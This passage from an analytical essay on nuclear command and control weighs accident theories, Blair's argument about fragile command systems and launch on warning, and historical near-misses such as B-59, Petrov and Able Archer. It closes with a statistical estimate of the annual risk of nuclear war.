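The optimists can point to how many false signals the system handled. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's count, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual data and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four situations led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the final level, which would have involved the president. Every serious case also ended with someone on the spot using good judgment, such as the driver at Volk Field. Schulman (2021), a later defender of the theory, argues that these organizations can use error to start working out how to manage uncertainty reliably. NORAD's changes after 1980 fit that description.

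Sagan accepted part of this. He wrote that the military had performed less well than the public knew, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed its problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety," not to incompetence. His evidence is strongest on learning, where the optimists have difficulty explaining Malmstrom and the repeated use of live equipment for tests. It is weaker on whether a catastrophe was bound to happen eventually, since the cases do not show how often such chains of events would end in one.

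Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that both theories rest on poor definitions. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and manufacturing as neither. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash, while refineries and chemical plants, which count as manufacturing, have many accidents. Perrow had admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident rate, which would make his theory circular. Leveson and colleagues want analysts to examine particular designs, because two plants in the same industry can differ greatly.

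They are just as critical of the optimists, who chose organizations with good safety records and then credited those records to whatever the organizations did. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The optimists studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Both organizations also used technology that had changed slowly and that their members understood almost completely.

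On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because doing so is almost always safe, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. An officer at SAC who saw missiles on a screen had no similarly safe option. Keeping the bombers on the ground was safe if the alarm was false, but it could have meant losing them if it was real.

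Their most useful distinction is between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still add up to an unsafe system. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the lander crashed even though every part had worked. Much of what happened at Thule was similar, because the bomb alarm's report of a nuclear explosion would have been accurate. Backups can't correct a flawed design because they only protect against parts that break.

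Perrow had argued that attempts to make these systems safer add complexity and so create new risks. Leveson and colleagues accept this for backups but note that engineers can also remove a hazard or separate parts that do not need to be connected. Several of the best repairs to the nuclear force took these approaches. Ending the airborne alert meant that planes no longer carried bombs over Greenland, the separate test center kept simulated attacks off the live displays, and the new message format prevented a stray digit from being mistaken for a missile.

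Sagan went further in *More Will Be Worse*. He urged the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, to store the parts of their weapons separately and away from the missiles and planes, and to give civilians control of the warheads. A false alarm caused by a bear or a faulty chip would then be very unlikely to start a war. But both countries would also need longer to retaliate, and they would need another way to ensure that enough weapons survived an attack.

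## Why did Blair think command systems undermined deterrence?

Sagan's proposals would give a country more time before it had to fire, but only if its leaders survived the attack and could still reach the people guarding the weapons. Bruce Blair doubted that either superpower could count on this, even with thousands of weapons ready to launch. He had served as a Minuteman launch officer and worked with Looking Glass, the plane from which a SAC general would direct a nuclear war if an attack destroyed the headquarters in Omaha. He came to believe that strategists had hardly considered whether anyone could still use the weapons after an attack, despite spending decades checking whether the weapons would survive one.

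### Missiles that survive and orders that don't

Analysts usually judged second-strike capability by counting the bombers, missiles and submarines likely to survive a surprise attack. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair (1985) argued that this method neglected the command system, which would have to detect the attack and coordinate the response. He concluded that this system was too weak for effective retaliation and that its weakness invited a Soviet first strike.

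Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and needs 50 of them to devastate an attacker. A surprise attack destroys 90%, so 100 survive. By the usual count this country has twice what it needs. But suppose that all 100 crews are waiting for one order, and that the order has only a 20% chance of getting out. If c is the chance that the command system delivers a valid order and s is the chance that enough weapons survive, the probability of retaliation is

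r = c × s

Here s is close to 1 and c is 0.2, so r is about 20%. Buying another 1,000 missiles would leave it at 20%.

Decapitation, an attack on a country's leaders and their communications, needs far fewer warheads than an attack on a thousand silos. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, describes a series of declassified studies that all found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. A nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronic equipment far away. In an online exchange about Davis's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), Blair recalled near panic at SAC in the early 1970s, when an assessment suggested that the pulse might bring down the Looking Glass plane within minutes. The plane's long trailing wire antenna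 also often jammed as the crew reeled it.

By the arithmetic of rational deterrence theory, a 20% risk of retaliation is still plenty. In the earlier example a 1% risk was enough to deter, so a Soviet leader thinking calmly about an attack out of the blue would have had little reason to try one. Blair's argument is stronger for a crisis, when each side fears that war is coming anyway and compares striking first with striking second. Let p be the probability that the enemy is about to attack, a the loss from striking first, and b the loss from waiting and being hit. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first looks better when

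p > a/b

If both command systems could survive any attack, striking first would save very little. If the loss was a = 95 from striking first and b = 100 from being struck first, a government would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming before it struck. But if a first strike would probably paralyze the enemy's command system and reduce the loss to 50, the government would need to be only slightly more than 50% sure. Each side also knows that the other's threshold has fallen, so it has reason to raise p, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, except that the vulnerable targets are headquarters and radio transmitters.

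### Letters from the president

Planners who could not count on the president surviving an attack had three ways to keep retaliation credible. Someone else could give the order, the president could give it before the warheads landed, or the country could attack first. Blair argued that each of these made an unintended war more likely.

In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower began approving predelegation, which gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, at first for defending the United States against enemy aircraft. In May 1957 he authorized broader instructions, and officials spent three years drafting them. The National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) contains a partly censored text. The instructions allowed the heads of SAC, the European Command, the Atlantic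 Command and a few other commands to use nuclear weapons if Soviet or Chinese forces made a major attack on the United States or on large American forces abroad and they had no time or no way to reach the president. Their authority lasted only until they could reach him or his successor.

Even if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and no nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking permission.

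Eisenhower knew this was risky. He tightened the language several times so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation," and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. Kennedy's advisers urged him to end the practice, but according to Blair, he neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones. General Thomas Power, who ran SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, therefore believed he could order a nuclear strike if he lost contact with Kennedy.

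Instructions written in advance could also be crude. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) describes a set code-named Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country was responsible. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson changed the instructions so that commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

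According to the National Security Archive, presidents predelegated partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. This makes some sense, because an enemy has less reason to kill the president if retaliation will follow anyway. But the instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s, so they could deter only an enemy who guessed they existed. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that presidents continued the practice through Ronald Reagan and that the government rolled it back at the end of the Cold War.

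### The Soviet alternative

Soviet leaders did not want generals to have this power. Blair attributed their refusal to a political culture in which control came from the top. Instead, the leaders dug deep command posts, including one called Grot in the granite of the Ural Mountains, and built a system called Perimeter to send the launch order if they could not.

According to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Perimeter's designers put radio equipment, in place of warheads, on special missiles in extremely strong silos. At the start of a nuclear war, these missiles would take off, fly above the destruction and broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles. The Soviet government approved the project in 1974 and deployed the system in 1985. Blair, who revealed its existence to the American public in a 1993 newspaper article, described it as a "dead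 hand" that automated retaliation, while Brown and Lewis call it semi-automatic.

The United States had similar rockets, six Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried transmitters. Their crews would have recorded the launch order by voice before firing them. But the crews normally had to receive the order from a command plane first, so the rockets were mainly a way to relay it. Perimeter, by contrast, was supposed to work even if an attack had killed or cut off the people entitled to give the order.

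The American and Soviet arrangements could have failed in different ways. An American general who lost contact with Washington might have had to decide whether it had been destroyed or the lines had failed, as SAC had to do when its lines to NORAD went silent in 1961. The Soviet system depended on its designers having correctly predicted what a real attack would look like.

Predelegation and Perimeter may have reduced the pressure for a hasty launch, even as they created new ways for a war to start. A president or general secretary who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less need to fire on a doubtful warning. Blair's account, by contrast, makes all three remedies sound like additions to the danger.

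### Thirty minutes

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Officials often call it launch under attack. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, although Strategic Air Command (SAC) used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation.

Suppose that Russia fires land-based missiles at American silos. They will take about 30 minutes to arrive.

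Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarizes a 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role. Operators must first distinguish a launch from the northern lights, solar glare and other interference. They then work out whether the missiles threaten the United States or its allies before notifying the command centers. According to the manual, some reports will always be wrong.

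According to Blair, warning crews have three minutes from the first reports, until about minute 4, to make a preliminary judgment about whether North America is under attack. An emergency conference then connects the president with senior advisers and the head of Strategic Command. In exercises and real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the advisers often did not learn about the conference in time, and sometimes none of them joined. A military aide near the president carries the "football," a satchel of war plans with a one-page summary of the main options. In some situations the head of Strategic Command may have only 30 seconds to explain the options.

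Radars should confirm the attack at about minute 15. American procedures call for two different kinds of sensor because a fault that causes a false reading in a heat detector is unlikely to cause one in a radar as well. But a ground-based radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The first radars built for this purpose gave about 15 minutes' warning, so they could not confirm an attack until half the flight was over.

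The president has to decide by about minute 23 for the American missiles to escape, because a 1975 RAND estimate had them reaching a high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. Much of the time before that goes to assembling the conference and briefing the president. Blair thought the president might have six minutes or less to deliberate, while Brown and Lewis cite an estimate of at most twelve.

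The president authenticates the order with a code from a card known as the "biscuit." The Pentagon then sends the crews a message shorter than a tweet, with the war plan, the start time and the code that unlocks the weapons. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how, in the Cold War, two officers at a Minuteman launch center checked the message, took two keys from a safe, strapped themselves into their chairs and turned the keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A second launch center or a command plane also had to "vote" for the launch. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch, and according to Blair, up to 400 could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

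Submarines close to the coast would leave much less time, particularly if they fired at Washington. The order would then have to go out before the city was destroyed, and sending it takes a couple of minutes once the president has decided. The table uses Blair's flight times, including a six-minute figure he took from Reagan's memoirs.

| Target and flight time | Minutes to detect and assess | Minutes to carry out the decision | Minutes left for the conference, briefing and decision |
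|---|---|---|---|
| Silos, 30 minutes | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Washington, 15 minutes | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Washington, 6 minutes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The Pentagon reached a similar conclusion in 1981. It looked at a case in which attacks on the command system came only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface, and found that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough. Launch on warning would therefore probably have failed against a decapitating attack, one of the main dangers that made a quick launch attractive. Blair said that SAC often practiced launch on warning in ideal conditions and that "it barely passed the test."

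### Rehearsed before it was approved

Many senior officials thought launch on warning was a terrible idea. The National Security Archive (2019) traces their objections back to the late 1950s. A government study from the period noted that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be called back, so it was "essential" not to launch them on a false warning. A few years later, a general defended a new warning satellite by saying it would make launch on warning possible. A witness recalled that McNamara was furious and that he said the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure enough survived.

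Objections to launch on warning continued under Richard Nixon. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half the initial warnings from one type of radar were false. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of several administrations, said that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. In 1970 the chief American arms negotiator, Gerard Smith, told Soviet negotiators that the policy would increase the risk of unwanted war. He quoted the defense secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt it.

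SAC was preparing to launch on warning anyway. Its planners worried that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from taking off. In 1968 they judged firing on warning "the best military answer," though a politically unacceptable one. New warning satellites entered service in the early 1970s, and Blair recalled that he practiced launching on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974. This fits Allison's organizational model well, since the crews had added launch on warning to their repertoire while civilian leaders were still saying they hoped nobody would choose it.

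It formally entered the main American war plan on October 1, 1979. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, supported it as a way to strengthen deterrence, although a study by his department had warned the year before that a president should not have to decide in a few minutes. Brown at first wanted an option that used only land-based missiles, but SAC persuaded him to include bombers and submarines.

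William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, wanted to cancel the option. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. Many of the Soviet silos on the target list would already be empty. If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the explosions from the first could destroy American warheads arriving in the second. His memo probably got no further than his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Within weeks, NORAD's screens showed the false attack of November 1979.

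Reagan's nuclear directive made it American policy not "to rely on" launch on warning irrevocably, but also to keep Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do. The documents show that presidents kept launch on warning as an option while SAC trained for it as the expected response. They do not show that any president adopted it as a rule. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces as the Cold War was ending, said that the planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch," which Blair called "jamming" the president.

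### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist, and Peter Stein gave the name "always/never dilemma" to the conflict between the two demands that Sagan described. Specialists call these demands positive and negative control, and measures that improve one often weaken the other.

For example, the United States put locks that need an outside code on its bombers in 1970, on its silo-based missiles in 1977 and on its submarines only in 1997. Submarines are the hardest forces to reach by radio, so a lock might have stopped a crew from retaliating after an attack on Washington. Without locks, a submarine's officers could physically launch its missiles on their own throughout the Cold War.

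The voting system for Minuteman missiles is a compromise. Five crews of two officers control each group of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch all 50. Blair explained that, because an attack might leave only one crew alive, a single crew can also start a timer that launches the missiles after at least half an hour unless another crew cancels it. This lets crews that are alive and alert stop two officers who have gone mad, while still allowing two officers to launch the missiles if the other crews are dead.

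In the 1990s, the Pentagon discovered that hackers might be able to take over a transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately obey an unexpected launch order. The Air Force's Minuteman crews did not get the same safeguard, because a delay might let an enemy destroy their missiles in the ground. Hayes reports a similar trade-off in the system that warns American forces overseas about shorter-range missiles. An operator normally has to take two actions to send a warning, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis.

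The dilemma gets worse once a war starts. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, imagine a president who orders a small nuclear strike just before leaving the White House by helicopter. The president, fearing a loss of communications, might also release a code that unlocks every land-based and submarine missile. If the president then decided to stop, technicians would need about a day to change the codes at a missile base, and submarines might take days or weeks to return to port. Until then, crews could launch more missiles without the president's authorization.

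### When both sides go on alert

Paul Bracken, an American strategist, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that danger could also come from the American and Soviet command systems acting on each other. Each side's satellites and listening posts watched the other's forces, so an alert by one side served as a warning to the other.

For example, the United States might send its bombers to more airfields as a precaution. Soviet intelligence would notice, and the Soviet military would bring its missiles to higher readiness. American satellites would detect that, and Strategic Air Command would take the next step on its checklist. Each step might be a sensible defensive measure, and all of this could happen without anyone deciding to go to war. Bracken compared this to the mobilizations of 1914. Standing down would also be difficult, because the side that did it first would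 be more exposed to attack.

Whether such a process dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose one side raises its readiness by 10 points, and each side responds to every increase with one that is 80% as large. The increases are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and add up to 50. If each response is instead 20% larger than the increase before it, the increases keep growing. Real alerts have a highest level, and the only step beyond it is to fire.

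This helps explain how Blair arrived at the third remedy, pre-emption. He argued that planners on both sides had so little confidence in retaliation that they preferred to strike first if war seemed imminent. The American record partly supports him. The war plan that Eisenhower approved in 1960 included a pre-emptive option, and the National Security Archive says the option remains in American plans. But Kennedy, after hearing that Soviet retaliation might kill 30 million Americans, said that pre-emption was "not possible for us."

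The Soviet evidence is harder to interpret. Blair (1993), in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, drew on interviews with Russian experts and former launch officers. Davis also thinks that Soviet leaders were prepared to pre-empt an imminent American attack. However, the National Security Archive reports that Soviet planners saw little chance of success because American forces were too widely dispersed. A plan to strike first does not show that a leader would have used it. Bracken's spiral is a plausible mechanism, but there are few cases to test it on because nobody has seen two fully alerted nuclear forces react to each other for long.

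Blair's reasoning also creates a problem for people who want to make weapons slower to launch. If both countries stored their warheads apart from their missiles, each might rush to reattach them in a crisis, and whoever finished first could attack the other. In 2010, the Obama administration gave this as a reason for keeping American missiles on alert. Brown and Lewis suggest changing the plans before the hardware, by having the president tell the military to prepare for retaliation that might come days after an attack. Blair wanted to go further and eliminate both silo-based missiles and launch on warning, relying instead on submarines that can wait for months. He still thought the command system needed repair first, since surviving submarines are useless if nobody can get orders to them.

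### Was the system really so fragile?

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, judged in 1985 that the United States could retaliate massively after a Soviet first strike. Davis considers this the most credible assessment of the period. Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles could each do enormous damage, and they used partly different communications. Some commanders had authority to act without the president. In a crisis, the government would probably also have taken extra precautions before any attack.

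Blair replied that he had seen SAC's own studies of its communications, tests of its radio equipment under jamming, and assessments of Looking Glass, and that they pointed to a significant risk of paralysis. He used this material in a study for Congress so secret that the National Security Archive has been unable to find it. Outsiders therefore can't settle the technical dispute. But Carter's side does not have to be entirely right about it, since even a small risk of retaliation should deter a deliberate attack.

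A second objection is that presidents were never as trapped as Blair suggested. For *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 experts, including former heads of Strategic Command. They stress that a president can always wait, that launching is an option and not the default, and that the United States does not rely on launching before impact. Even if it lost its silos, it would still have submarines at sea. Officers had recognized every past false missile warning as false before a president had to decide whether to launch.

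Chambers and colleagues worry more about a mistake during a war, when officials might misread what an enemy has done or intends. They also accept a large part of Blair's argument, that a president who thought the command system was fragile might feel pressure to fire before it failed. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons scholar, takes a similar middle position in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007). He doubts that "hair trigger" is a helpful phrase but shares Blair's concern about how the command system would perform under extreme stress.

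Defenders of launch on warning also argue that uncertainty helps to deter. A Soviet general planning to destroy a thousand American missiles had to consider that his warheads might hit empty silos. Chambers and colleagues still make this argument about Russia. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to the Soviets on this point. The argument is sound for a deliberate attack. But the uncertainty is convincing only if the United States really can launch in minutes, which means it could also launch on a false warning. Gerard Smith accepted that Soviet doubts might help to deter an attack but still thought the danger was greater.

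### Launch postures today

The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each criticized this while running for president, then left it largely unchanged. In 2013 Obama's government told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack but keep the ability to do it. An earlier agreement between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries made little difference, since crews can restore the targets almost instantly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American policy since the Cold War has consistently been to be ready to launch promptly on warning.

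The growing number of missile launches around the world has made the warning crews' job harder. Blair wrote in 2018 that it had led officers to notify presidents of ambiguous threats several times. Hayes recommends that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with one another, so that each can better predict how the others will interpret a launch.

Russia's posture is less well documented. Blair thought that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as the warning systems improved, but Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture. President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia would launch once its warning system had confirmed an attack. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack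 among the conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, but does not define how reliable the information would have to be.

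## How close were the near-accidents?

No known near-accident with nuclear weapons led to a nuclear war, so people can draw opposite lessons from the same event. Chatham House (2022), a British research institute, reports that experts still disagree about which events count as near misses. In 1962, a car raced down the runway at Volk Field to stop nuclear-armed interceptors responding to a mistaken alarm. One could say that the alarm system failed and the driver arrived just in time, or that the base acted as a safe organization does by checking the alarm and correcting the mistake.

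### What a safe ending can prove

The safe endings are some evidence of good safeguards, but a short run of them is very weak evidence against a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe. Suppose that five similar near-accidents all ended safely. If good safeguards give each event a 99% chance of ending safely and pure luck gives it 50%, the five safe endings favor safeguards over luck by (0.99/0.5)⁵, or about 30 to 1. If the rival view is instead that each event had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, they favor safeguards by only (0.99/0.9)⁵, or about 1.6 to 1.

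How close each event came to an accident depends partly on how many independent barriers remained and whether the barrier that stopped it was designed to do so. A rule that two kinds of sensor must agree will probably still be in force next time, but an officer who stayed calm might not be on duty.

### A crowded stairway on B-59

On October 27, 1962, the day Soviet generals shot down a U-2 over Cuba, American ships and planes cornered the Soviet submarine B-59. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the version most people have heard, depth charges were exploding around the submerged submarine, its captain wanted to fire, and an officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused the consent the captain needed. The National Security Archive lists a May 2026 headline that called Arkhipov "the reason most people alive today exist."

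Evidence that the National Security Archive published in 2022 suggests a different sequence of events. B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Planes were flying 20 to 30 meters overhead, shining searchlights and firing cannon past the boat. Savitsky was dazzled and thought war had begun. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

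Ketov was not on board, and the members of B-59's crew who confirmed the order had not seen the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had seen it, but in his only known public account, from 1997, he left out his own role and used the word "nuclear" only when mentioning a newspaper headline. He did say the captain could have dived instinctively and concluded he was at war.

If Ketov's account is right, some barriers remained. The torpedo officer had to receive the order, the crew had to carry it out, and Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond to the loss of his ships. But a blocked stairway and a colleague who looked more carefully at the lights stopped Savitsky, and nobody had planned either. Of the events in this section, B-59 best supports people who credit luck.

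### Petrov's satellites and Yeltsin's briefcase

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were terrible. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning center, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the radars had detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

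Petrov, who is often credited with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war, could not launch anything. His superiors, the general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, all stood between his report and a launch, and the radars would have continued to show no missiles. Those barriers were part of the system's design, as was having an officer assess the warnings. But the design only partly explains Petrov's judgment. He later said that his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would probably have reported an attack.

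Petrov's alarm is hard to rank against other false alarms. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) ranked alarms by the three stages of American review. A signal from one kind of sensor leads to a missile display conference, apparent confirmation by a second kind leads to a threat assessment conference, and high confidence in the attack leads to a missile attack conference with the president. The June 1980 false alarm reached the second stage, and Barrett and colleagues considered Petrov's alarm roughly equivalent to that. They knew of only one false alarm, in either country, that had reached the third stage.

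On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes, the operators could see on radar that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

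The 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm went further up the chain of command than Petrov's, but it was probably less dangerous. Only one rocket was involved, the tracking system worked, and Russia was on fairly good terms with the United States. Chatham House studied both cases partly to compare how the security environment affected the decisions. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to appear in command, so his remark is weak evidence that he came close to ordering a launch.

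Tension can remove a safeguard against false alarms. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's explanation that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (general signs that an enemy was preparing for war), and had high confidence in a warning when any two of the three were positive. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to produce high confidence in a false warning.

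### Who was afraid of Able Archer?

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It looked more realistic than earlier exercises. According to a British intelligence report that the National Security Archive reproduces, NATO had substantially changed its message formats, and its messages moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. In the frightening version of the story, Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first.

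American signals intelligence found that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe, decided not to respond with an alert of his own. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried" and that some of their forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The board commended Perroots for avoiding escalation.

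The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he found that Warsaw Pact observers of the exercise were not alarmed and that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence program that supposedly set off the fear of a surprise attack, was far from operational at the time. Torigian (2021) opened his review of Miles, *Article Review 1024*, with other famous Cold War stories that are probably false, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations. The dates of the exercise are also disputed. The British report gives November 2 to 11, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an Air Force report from the time as evidence against those dates.

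The two sides may contradict each other less than they seem to. Asking whether "the Soviets" feared an attack treats the Soviet Union as a single actor. An air army could have prepared its nuclear weapons while intelligence officers elsewhere watched the exercise calmly and the leaders in Moscow hardly thought about it. In a report quoted by the National Security Archive, the CIA admitted that it did not know how far different parts of the Soviet security apparatus had used the war scare for their own purposes.

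Soviet leaders would still have had to choose to attack, a considerable barrier, and Miles gives good reasons to think they were far from doing so. But the decision that stopped an exchange of alerts was improvised. Perroots, who made it, asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun raising the readiness of their forces, and two senior CIA officials agreed that another officer in his position might have recommended doing so.

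### A missile that did get away

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The missile crashed about 124 kilometers inside the country and killed nobody. The safeguards against an accidental launch failed completely. The damage was small because the missile carried no live warhead and came down away from crowds, and because Pakistan did not fire back.

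India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, and first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found they had deviated from standard operating procedures. This fits Sagan's observation that organizations tend to blame the operator.

Pakistan could tell that there was only one missile, and it had time to wait for the impact. Its restraint was therefore sensible, but India could not count on it. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests did not cover cruise missiles, and India did not promptly use the military hotline to explain. Waiting would have been much harder if several missiles had arrived during a border crisis, or if one had landed on an airbase.

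### Careful people or lucky ones?

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, thinks writers have exaggerated the dangers. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none had come very close to nuclear use. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had behaved responsibly. He therefore rejects the claim that the world survived by luck.

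Much of the record supports him. Officers identified every false missile warning in time, and the popular accounts of B-59 and Petrov leave out barriers that remained. But his argument shows more convincingly that people behaved well than that the systems were safe. Relying on an officer's care is less safe than relying on a careful procedure if the next person on duty might behave differently.

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, disagrees. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report he co-wrote, argued that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. If that is right, one cannot credit the protocol. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), Pelopidas also accused scholars of a "survivability bias." Because the world has survived, they find it hard to take seriously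 that it might not have, and they overestimate how much anyone was in control.

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) contrasted Tertrais's conclusion with that of the Chatham House report. The disagreement is partly about what "close" means. If an event had a 3% chance of leading to nuclear war, Tertrais could say it was not close because a safe ending was very likely, while Pelopidas could say that nobody should have to rely on a 97% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Both would be right. A government that went through ten such events would face about a 26% chance of at least one war.

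### What 77 years without a nuclear war can rule out

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. By 2026, two or more hostile countries had therefore held nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. Let p be the probability of such a war in any one year. If p is the same every year and the years are independent, the probability of getting through n years without a war is

(1 − p)ⁿ

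The usual statistical test rejects any value of p that would have given so good a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives the test is the one for which (1 − p)⁷⁷ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038

A constant risk of up to about 3.8% a year is thus compatible with the record at the 95% level. The table shows what different annual risks would imply for the past and for an 85-year lifetime starting now.

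| Constant annual risk | Chance of 77 years without a war | Chance of at least one war in 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 35% |
| 1% | 46% | 57% |
| 2% | 21% | 82% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 96% |
| 10% | 0.03% | More than 99.9% |

Hellman (2020), an engineer who has spent years trying to estimate this risk, considers 10% a year almost surely too high. The table supports his view, but it also shows that a world with a 1% annual risk would have had almost an even chance of a record as clean as ours. Hellman points out that at 1% a year, a child born today is more likely than not to see a nuclear war, whereas a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to that of an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction, would be acceptable. The clean record is weak evidence for choosing between these two estimates because it puts an upper limit on the risk but no lower limit.

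The 3.8% figure does not mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is lower. To claim that, one would have to say how likely each value of p seemed before looking at the record.

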